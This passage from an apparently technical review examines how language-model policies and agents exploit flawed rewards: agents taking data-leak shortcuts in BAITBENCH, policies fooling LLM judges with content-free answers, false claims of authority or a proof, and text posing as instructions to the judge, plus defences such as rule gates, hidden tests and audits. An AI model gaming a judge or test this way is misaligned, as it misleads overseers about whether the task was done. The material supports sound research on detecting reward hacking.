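Defenders of explicit rewards can reply that a designer should fix the check, for example by guiding the search with a fast, imperfect evaluator and accepting only results that pass a strict one. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) takes this approach. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic to look for a better bound on how the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. A separate program then converted the solution to exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that kept the bound valid. Numerical errors may have misdirected the search, but they can't make the final bound wrong.

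Zhong and colleagues look for loopholes in a check before anyone relies on it. One model tries to pass the check without doing the task, another repairs the check, and the process repeats. A designer can also reduce the opportunities for exploitation by limiting what the model can edit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to using AI in research on computer systems, reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only parts of them. These measures work against flaws that someone can find or rule out, but an attacker model that looks for ways to pass a constraint check may never test whether the answer is useful.

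Hidden tests catch solutions that improve only the visible score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. The hidden data contained only new users, for whom the lookup was useless.

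Seven agents, based on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used such shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs. Prompts that warned against them lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. On the two tasks with a numerical target, the median rise in error from public to hidden data was 1.005 for runs that judges had labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. (The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their labels.)

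Hidden tests stop working if the search repeatedly uses them to choose candidates, because the hidden score then becomes another reward to exploit. Hidden tests also can't detect a requirement that both they and the visible tests omit. The models Yoon and colleagues trained got better at meeting constraints on new prompts while their answers got worse, so a hidden test of constraints would have recorded an improvement.

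### Adding a judge behind a rule gate

A rule gate lets a judge affect the reward only for outputs that pass a coded check. In search, if a judge chooses only among valid plans, the worst it can do is pick one the user likes less than another.

Yoon and colleagues tested a weaker gate in training. If $v$ is the share of constraints met and $q$ the judge's score, the reward is

$$r=v+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[v>0\text{ and }q>\tau],$$

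where the last factor is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ is the judge's average score on the training prompts. An answer has to meet only one constraint to qualify for the bonus. But the training prompts had at most five constraints, so meeting one more was always worth at least 0.2. The judge could therefore never lift an answer above another that met more constraints.

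They compared this reward with CALIF, using either the model itself or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge:

| Model | Reward | Constraints met | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| | Rules and the model's own judgment | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| | Rules and larger judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| | Rules and the model's own judgment | 39.3% | 5.23 |
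| | Rules and larger judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

CALIF met more constraints, but training with the larger judge produced the highest quality for both models. Some of that advantage may come from how quality was measured, because GPT-5.6 Sol rated it with the same prompt the judges used during training. CALIF came first on all nine other measures of instruction following for Tülu and on six of them for Qwen, though several differences were small. It also takes less compute because it needs no judge during training. The comparison does not rule out judges in general, since the larger judge was far weaker than the best current models.

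Keeping the judge's bonus small also limits the judge's influence less than it seems to. When all the answers in a group meet the same number of constraints, their rewards can differ only in the bonus, and standard GRPO rescales those differences so that their small size no longer matters. Once a model reliably meets the constraints, the judge alone determines which answers the model learns to prefer.

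## How judge rewards fail under optimisation

Designers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers from a model that was not optimised against that judge. Search and training then favour whatever gets a high score, so a type of answer that was too rare to affect the measured accuracy can become common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a judge that was 97.9 percent accurate on a small model's mathematics answers, with correct and wrong answers weighted equally. The same judge accepted a single meaningless symbol as the right answer to 63 percent of problems. They then taught policies to write such answers occasionally and trained them against the judge on hard problems. In all three runs, the policy learned to exploit a flaw of this kind.

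### Noise, steady biases and content-free answers

A judge's error may be random, changing from one call to the next. It may also be a consistent bias, such as scoring longer answers higher, or a large error that occurs only on a rare type of answer, such as one with no content. These errors can produce the same accuracy figure, but optimisation affects them differently.

For best-of-N, noise and bias can be equally harmful. Suppose plan quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The top-scoring plan out of 100 is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the average plan, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge. This holds whether the error is random or comes from the plan's length, provided length is unrelated to quality. In both cases, a larger N still gives better plans on average.

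Random noise in a judge's scores is outside the policy's control and tends to average out over many training updates. But if the judge favours longer answers, the policy can keep raising its reward by writing more, even after the extra text has begun to make the answers worse.

Judges that compare two candidates often favour the one in a particular position in the prompt, as Müller and Kudenko's judge did. If the program randomises the order, this bias becomes noise that the policy can't exploit. A bias towards a confident tone is more dangerous because the policy chooses its own words. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave judges answers that included a claim of correctness and a mention of a proof, but no working. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9 percent of them, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted none.

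*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that builds known biases into rubric judges. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases that were less related to the task.

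### How hard best-of-N and training push

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, since the output has to be among the N samples. Before any special preparation, the policy that Lyu and colleagues studied wrote known exploits in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, about 0.17 percent of problems would have an exploit among 16 candidates, and about 10 percent would have one among 1,000. Tree search compounds this effect by selecting repeatedly. If it keeps one of five sampled actions at each of six steps, it can make a plan up to $5^6$, or 15,625, times as likely.

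Training has no such ceiling, because each time the judge rewards an exploit, the update makes that exploit more likely, and later steps sample and reward it more often. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only generic opening phrases, in fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge accepted. But training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples it. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, the unprepared policy wrote five exploits in 76,800 responses and never came to rely on them.

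Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of this pressure in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied trained reward models, not prompted judges. A large reward model stood in for the true objective and labelled the data on which they trained smaller ones. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original policy, a standard measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. The true reward gained was roughly

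$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\ln d),$$

with constants fitted to each method and reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, while the small model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, so it grows very slowly with N. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the true reward would peak at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and return to its starting level at about 200 billion samples. A long reinforcement learning run can move the policy much further, but the distances are not directly comparable because reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in true reward.

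These curves show a gradual decline under a reward with continuous values. Later work on judges and checkers that only accept or reject found that the outcome depends on which errors the policy can learn to trigger. Some runs collapse even though their error rates start low, and some lose almost nothing despite high error rates.

### Errors that average out and errors a policy can learn

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, and deliberately corrupted the unit test results that supplied its reward. In their main experiment, they reversed every result in a GRPO group with a chosen probability. When that probability was 20 percent or less, the average score on new problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with correct results. The score was about 2 points lower at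 30 percent and substantially lower at 40 percent. The small losses are uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the change at 20 percent corruption runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i-pA_i=(1-2p)A_i.$$

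At 20 percent, 60 percent of the signal is left and still points the right way. (The clipping in GRPO makes this only approximate.) Errors that hit single answers can change which answers in a group look best, and they did more damage at the same rate of 10 percent:

| Source of the training reward | Best score on new problems |
|---|---|
| Correct test results | 90.0 |
| One test in ten reversed for every answer in the group | 89.3 |
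| All results reversed for one group in ten | 89.1 |
| All results reversed for one answer in ten | 86.4 |
| One result in ten reversed independently | 85.4 |
| Language model judge, 30 billion parameters | 87.1 |
| Language model judge, 4 billion parameters | 70.4 |

The judges had to predict whether each test would pass without running the program. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the score on new problems fell from 70.4 to 65.2. Each judge result comes from a single run. Plesner and colleagues drew new artificial errors each time a problem came up, so the tolerance for errors they found does not extend to a judge that repeats the same mistake.

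Other studies of random errors agree in part. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were reversed, against 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed. In theory, random errors should slow learning but not stop it as long as $J=1-\alpha-\beta$ is positive, but $J$ was 0.4 in the run that collapsed.

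*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random reward errors with errors that depend on what the policy writes. The policies added and subtracted long decimals, so a program could compute the true reward. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also only delayed learning, because one policy learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

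Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker also passed answers close to the right one, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps, and learning stalled. Results were even worse when it passed close answers on only one side of the right one, although it then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. This was probably because it trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Egashira and colleagues also tried checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. With a polite opening word, the policy added the word and still got most of the sums right. With the name of a programming language, it wrote code that it had no way to run and invented the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in that run ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. The difference lies in what Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage of a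 pattern $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the pattern and $A^*$ is their advantage under the correct checker. Rewarding a frequent pattern with a negative $C$ led to collapse, and rewarding one with a positive $C$ led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative $C$ usually died out before they could do harm.

### Rule-based and model-based answer checkers

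In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the judge had the reference answer in its prompt. They then tested ten content-free answers on a dozen judges. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 66.2 percent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4 percent, GPT-4o 10.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7 percent. Larger models were not always harder to fool, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9.0 percent.

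Huang and colleagues found Qwen2.5-72B far more robust than Zhao and colleagues did, with meaningless symbols accepted in only 0.4 percent of cases. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their prompt for general-purpose judges and instructed the judge to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving out the question made judges much harder to fool. The two studies also used different problems and exploits. A judge's false-positive rate depends on both the model and the prompt, so a designer who edits the prompt has to measure the rate again.

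Rule-based checkers have the opposite weakness of rejecting correct answers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, more than 99 percent of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average. That share rose as the models writing the answers got stronger. To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues added a small judge that reviews whatever the rules reject, which raised the average score after training from 55.0 to 57.3.

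They then fine-tuned that judge on labelled examples. On answers the rules had not accepted, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 68 to 73 percent and its recall (the share of correct answers accepted) from 49 to 62 percent. But after about 450 training steps with the improved judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The policy had begun to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6.

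As in *SearchArt*, the rules in this hybrid never reject an answer outright, so every content-free answer reaches the judge. A plan validator avoids this by rejecting invalid plans before they reach the judge.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes the exploit and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define the exposure of a pattern as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, $\hat p$, times the judge's false-positive rate on it. Their training runs sampled 256 answers per step, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start is

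$$256\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}.$$

In one run, the policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13 percent of its outputs, and the judge accepted 61 percent of these, giving 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The policy promised a proof without giving one in 0.59 percent of its outputs, and the judge accepted 90 percent of these, giving 1.4 rewarded answers per step. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60, although the judge accepted it at a lower rate. An estimate recorded before training was step 82, with a 90 percent range of 44 to 153.

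The experiments covered 14 families of exploits, including empty formatting and text posing as instructions to the judge. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever wrote any of them, so Lyu and colleagues seeded them by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploits. They varied each family's share between low, medium and high across runs so that how often the policy wrote an exploit did not depend on how easily that exploit fooled the judge. They then trained the policy against seven judges in 36 main runs, including three unseeded controls. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that were wrong, followed the pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least 5 points in two consecutive evaluations.

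Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest production rate in only 2. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. The judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3 percent accuracy, was exploited in only one.

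All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the policy originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's normalisation helps to explain why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The factor 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of answers to hard problems and 64 percent of answers to easy ones, which gives accepted answers advantages of 1.87 and 0.70. An exploit also gains only if it passes more often than the average answer. One that passes 61 percent of the time does far better than average on the hard problems and slightly worse on the easy ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, a policy that fails most planning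 problems and has a judge as its only reward is in the same position as the policies that exploited these judges.

Six further runs tested the idea with less seeding. Each used only two exploits, which made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first, and exploitation began within the predicted range. Exposure is less predictive of what happens later. In three of the runs, the other exploit, which the judge accepted more often, eventually took over.

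The evidence comes from one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and exploits that were already known. Seeding made the experiment possible, but the results do not show how often larger policies find such flaws on their own.

### What a rubric leaves out

Rubrics break a vague judgment into specific questions, which might seem harder to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

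With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 percent of the medical criteria and the strong judge 4.8 percent, so the initial error rates were a poor predictor of how far the two shares would diverge.

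Both judges made the same three types of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or accepted material that was on topic but did not meet the criterion. Each type accounted for roughly a third of the errors throughout training, but the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the other judge.

Using a better judge doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. The panel preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but mostly preferred the untrained model's answers without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics gave 90.2 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain and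 8.6 percent to being correct or leaving things out. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by adding material, and the answers got much longer during training.

These results rely on language models as the final judges, and judges without a rubric may have their own biases. The trained model also kept improving on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. But HealthBench gives 76.1 percent of its weight to what an answer contains, so it may reward the same additions. Only subject experts could settle which of the two assessments is right, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against such experts only on individual criteria.

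### Stronger judges and repaired judges

Stronger or newer judges can reduce these failures, but they do not always prevent them. Stronger judges greatly reduced the errors in rubric training, and Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted almost none of the exploits that Lyu and colleagues tried. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also from 2026, rejected nearly all of them but accepted one on 84.7 percent of problems, and policies trained against it exploited that flaw. A low average acceptance rate across many exploits is therefore not enough to show that a judge is robust, because a policy may need only one exploit that works.

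Policies may still learn to fool a judge that reasons before it decides. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against such judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6 percent in creative writing this way.

Some of the most robust scorers give a verdict without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one of these, xVerify, and xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. They suggest that a judge is easier for misleading text to influence when it writes out its reasoning first. However, xVerify was trained specifically to compare mathematical answers with a reference, so it counts as a trained reward model here. Its success does not show that a prompted judge would be safe if it answered without written reasoning.

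A designer can also repair the judge. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The judge then accepted almost none of the content-free answers it was tested on, none of which had been in that data, and it agreed with people as well as before. They did not train a policy against the retrained judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, repairing a judge before training prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

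The remaining flaws matter because a policy can switch to them. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs. Updating a judge during training therefore has to be repeated, with new exploits collected from the current policy each time. There is little evidence on how well this works over a long training run. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

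### Several judges, reference answers and exact checks

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Iyengar's results on shared errors were discouraging, and Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent judges. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated calls did not reliably stop content-free answers, and sometimes let more through. If a judge accepts an exploit 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over many calls will almost always accept it.

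A reference answer alone doesn't stop a judge from accepting bad answers. The judges in the mathematics studies described here all had one and still accepted the content-free answers. A reference helps more when a program compares the answers, but the program also rejects correct answers in unexpected forms.

An exact check can also be too slow or expensive to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed checker and an exact one. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to delay training that would otherwise have plateaued, rather than stall it. Preventing a collapse took an exact check on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker, while also learning to solve the problem. Formal planning rarely needs this compromise, because replaying a plan takes much less computation than asking a language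 model about it.

### Audits before and during training

Researchers can measure exposure, meaning whether the policy will come across a particular flaw, before training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5 percent of what one training run generates, and tried each exploit on 471 problems. The audit that Arunkumar and colleagues use measures selection error, which concerns how well the judge ranks a chosen set of outputs.

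Egashira and colleagues object that error rates measured at the start cannot predict the outcome, as their one-sided checker shows. This is a reason not to rely on a single average rate. The objection applies less to an audit that checks each pattern separately, but such an audit covers only the patterns someone thought to include. It can also miss any new mistakes the judge makes as the policy's answers change.

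A designer therefore also needs a signal during training that does not come from the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program computes the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end or close to it, so it did not indicate the peak. A designer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

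## Reward functions written in code by language models

A language model judge assesses every candidate, so each candidate is a new chance to fool it. A designer can instead have a language model write a goal test, heuristic or reward function once, as code, and then run the search or training without the model. This makes the reward explicit, and people can read and test the code before relying on it. The model can still make mistakes in the code, and the harm they do depends on what the code controls.

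### Thought of Search

In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz, Kokel and colleagues had GPT-4 write two Python functions for each of four domains, a goal test and a successor function. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that one legal action can reach. A person who understood the problem read the code and pointed out any mistakes for GPT-4 to correct. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then used the functions on every problem in the domain, without calling the model again.

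They repeated this five times for each domain:

| Domain | Problems | Average model calls for the whole domain | Seconds to solve all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 |
| Small crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 9.7 |
| PrOntoQA (logic questions) | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 |

Katz and colleagues report 100 percent accuracy for all five versions in every domain. By comparison, Tree of Thoughts solved 75 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles with about 100 model calls each. Reasoning via Planning, the tree search of Hao and colleagues, gave a correct proof for 78.8 percent of the logic questions. Katz and colleagues estimate that Reasoning via Planning would need about 482,000 calls for the Blocksworld problems. They calculated this figure from the search settings rather than measuring it, but the gap is too wide for the exact number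 to matter much.

The crossword comparison is less fair because the search received ten possible answers for each clue, including the right one, while Tree of Thoughts had to generate its own answers.

Even short, readable code can contain an error that is easy to miss. In Katz and colleagues' published example for the Game of 24, the goal test checks whether the last remaining number equals 24, but the successor function uses Python's floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The only solution to the puzzle 3, 3, 8, 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3), which Python evaluates as 23.99999999999999, so the search would wrongly report the puzzle as unsolvable. Katz and colleagues say that one of their 1,362 puzzles is unsolvable. It may be this one, but they do not say which it is. Using exact fractions would remove the error.

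### Replacing the human reviewer with tests

Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search* (2026), replaced the person's feedback with automatic tests. Their system, AutoToS, works as follows:

1. The language model writes a successor function and a goal test.
2. The program runs the goal test on a few states with known answers. In the Game of 24, the state [24] is a goal and [24, 1] is not.
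3. The program runs a search on a few example problems and checks each new state. It looks for functions that take longer than a second, functions that accidentally change the state they were given, and obviously impossible results. In the Game of 24, for instance, each step must leave exactly one number fewer.
4. The program checks that the successor function finds certain states that are known to be reachable.

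When a test fails, the program sends the model the state that caused the failure and asks it to explain and fix the mistake. It allows at most ten calls per function. The tests look for four kinds of error:

| Error in the code | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| The goal test accepts a state that is not a goal | It can return plans that stop short of the goal |
| The goal test rejects a goal | It can miss plans and report solvable problems as unsolvable |
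| The successor function returns an impossible state | It can return plans with illegal actions |
| The successor function omits a possible state | It can miss plans or find only longer ones |

Accepting false goals or impossible states breaks soundness. Omissions break completeness, and optimality too if they hide the shortest plan.

Cao and colleagues tested five models on the four earlier domains and Sokoban. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls per domain, about as many as with a human reviewer. Its final code solved every problem in all five runs in four of the domains, and an average of 93 percent in Sokoban. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini needed 4.8 to 10.0 calls. Its first attempts at Blocksworld solved no problems, and its code that passed every test solved 83 percent.

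Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is correct. Three of the models wrote Blocksworld code that let the gripper unstack a block while already holding another, which made the held block disappear. Suppose D sits on C, C sits on A, and the only goal is to put A on B. The shortest valid plan has six actions. With the faulty code, the gripper can unstack D and then C without putting D down, so breadth-first search, which looks for the shortest plan, would return an invalid one with five actions.

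In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that let the player push a box onto a square that already held another box. The code passed its unit tests but solved no problems correctly. A simple optional check that no two objects share a square would have caught the error, but these runs didn't include it. Cao and colleagues accept that no set of tests guarantees soundness, and they validated every plan separately, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban.

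### Sampling heuristics and keeping the best

Breadth-first search is enough for these problems because they are small. The Blocksworld problems have four or five blocks, whereas those in the 2023 International Planning Competition have up to 488. A search on that scale needs a heuristic, and Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write one for each domain:

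1. The prompt contains the domain's PDDL rules, two training problems, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code and a list of common mistakes.
2. The program sends this prompt 25 times, which gives 25 heuristics.
3. Each heuristic guides a greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate, on 99 training problems with a limit of five minutes each.
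4. The program keeps the heuristic that solves the most training problems, with speed as the tie-breaker.

The chosen heuristic then guides the search on 90 new and mostly larger problems in the same domain. The table gives results for eight domains, all with the planner Pyperplan. The baseline is the FF heuristic, a standard general-purpose estimate based on a simplified problem in which actions never delete facts.

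| Heuristic | Problems solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|
| None (breadth-first search) | 120 |
| Written by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 214 |
| FF | 243 |
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | 283 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 296 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 305 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |

Pyperplan is a teaching tool written in Python, and Fast Downward is a much faster planner written in C++. In Fast Downward, the FF heuristic solved 295 problems, the goal count solved 294, and the best general heuristic solved 324. A statistical method that learns a heuristic for each domain solved 371. The DeepSeek-R1 heuristics matched the best learned heuristics despite running in the slower Pyperplan, and they cost about 77 cents per domain.

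The DeepSeek-R1 heuristics solved 130 more problems than FF in Pyperplan, 112 of them in the Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport domains. In Floortile, a domain in which robots paint tiles, they solved four problems and FF solved ten.

For each misplaced block named in the goal, the Blocksworld heuristic adds 1, plus 2 for every block above it. In the three-block problem, it gives 5 to the trap state, with B on C and C on A, and 2 to the state with all blocks on the table, so unlike the goal count, it steers the search away from the trap. These values assume that C, which has no position in the goal, never counts as misplaced. The heuristic can overestimate the distance to the goal, because it counts a block again for each misplaced block beneath it.

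Pyperplan computes the states and tests the goal with its own code, so the search stays sound even with a poor heuristic. The plans can still be long. In Miconic, a domain about lifts, the DeepSeek-R1 heuristic led to several plans of up to 1,500 steps, while plans found with the FF heuristic never exceeded 800 steps. A heuristic can also make the search incomplete if it wrongly gives a state an infinite value, because planners may treat that value as proof that the goal can't be reached from that state. The prompt includes this error in its list of common mistakes.

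### Returning counterexamples instead of scores

Choosing the best of 25 heuristics doesn't show why the others failed. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (May 2026), Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp gave the language model more specific feedback by checking whether a heuristic is "direct". Starting from the initial state, the checker follows only actions that lead to a lower heuristic value. The heuristic is direct if every non-goal state reached this way has a successor with a lower value.

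A direct heuristic makes search unnecessary. Hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to a successor with a lower value and never backtracks, must reach a goal. The value falls at every step, so hill climbing never visits a state twice, and with finitely many states it must stop. It can stop only at a goal, because every other state it reaches has a successor with a lower value.

The block heuristic defined earlier is not direct. In the three-block problem, it gives the starting state a value of 6 and the state where the gripper holds B a value of 5, so picking up B looks like progress. But the gripper can then only put B back or stack it on C, and either move returns the value to 6. The checker would return the state where the gripper holds B, its value and the values of its successors. It would also find a similar failure if the gripper picks up A before B is on C. Adding 2 whenever the held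 block's destination is not ready raises the values of both holding states and makes the heuristic direct for this problem.

That repair fails on a problem that Pereira and colleagues describe. Block 1 is on block 2 and block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. Two blocks have to move, so the initial value is 4. Lifting either block raises it to 5 because the block's destination is still covered, so no first action lowers the value. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first heuristic had this flaw. After the checker returned counterexamples, the model wrote a version that detects when two blocks are in each other's way and adds 2 from the start. The initial value is then 6, and lifting either block lowers it to 5.

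The program allows up to ten repairs, and each repair prompt contains all the earlier attempts and their counterexamples. Pereira and colleagues tested the method on ten domains with 900 new problems, and ran the earlier sampling method with the same language model:

| Heuristic | Solved with greedy best-first search | Solved with hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 samples | 573 | 430 |
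| Repaired using the number of problems solved | 573 | 412 |
| Repaired using counterexamples | not reported | 623 |

The counterexample method needed an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain instead of 25. The method in the third row uses the same repair loop but tells the model only which problem the search failed to solve and how many states it expanded. That feedback gave no advantage over sampling, so the gain comes from the counterexamples and not from repeated attempts.

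The gain did not extend to Blocksworld, where the repaired heuristics solved an average of 77 of the 90 problems with hill climbing, while the best of 25 samples solved all 90. Pereira and colleagues also report that checking candidates took about 1,150 times less computation than before, 10.75 minutes per domain instead of 206.25 hours. But 206.25 hours is exactly what 25 heuristics would need if each used the full five minutes on all 99 training problems. This compares an average with a worst case, so the true saving is smaller.

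The checker also covers only the training problems and passes a heuristic if it finds no violation within 30 seconds, so it does not prove that the heuristic is direct for the whole domain. Even so, hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs. The other unsolved runs reached the time limit. When hill climbing gets stuck, it returns no plan, so a flaw in the heuristic can make the search incomplete but not unsound.

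### Generated rewards for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines what the policy learns, so an error in generated reward code can teach it the wrong behavior. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small neural networks trained with PPO, mostly in grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

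One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps would match a final reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 percent of attempts. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common failure was code that represented the environment incorrectly, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

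They then tried a repair loop. The program trains an agent for 500 attempts and computes its average reward and success rate. If the reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent, the program warns the language model of possible reward hacking. If both are very low, it warns that the reward may be too weak. The model can revise the function up to three times before the full training run. The table gives average success rates over ten runs:

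| Task | No added reward | Generated once | Generated and repaired | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without any added reward. The method does not prevent this, because the generated functions do not have the form of potential-based shaping and can change which policy is best. When five agents were trained on DoorKey-8×8 with each of five functions written by the language model, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variance between runs.

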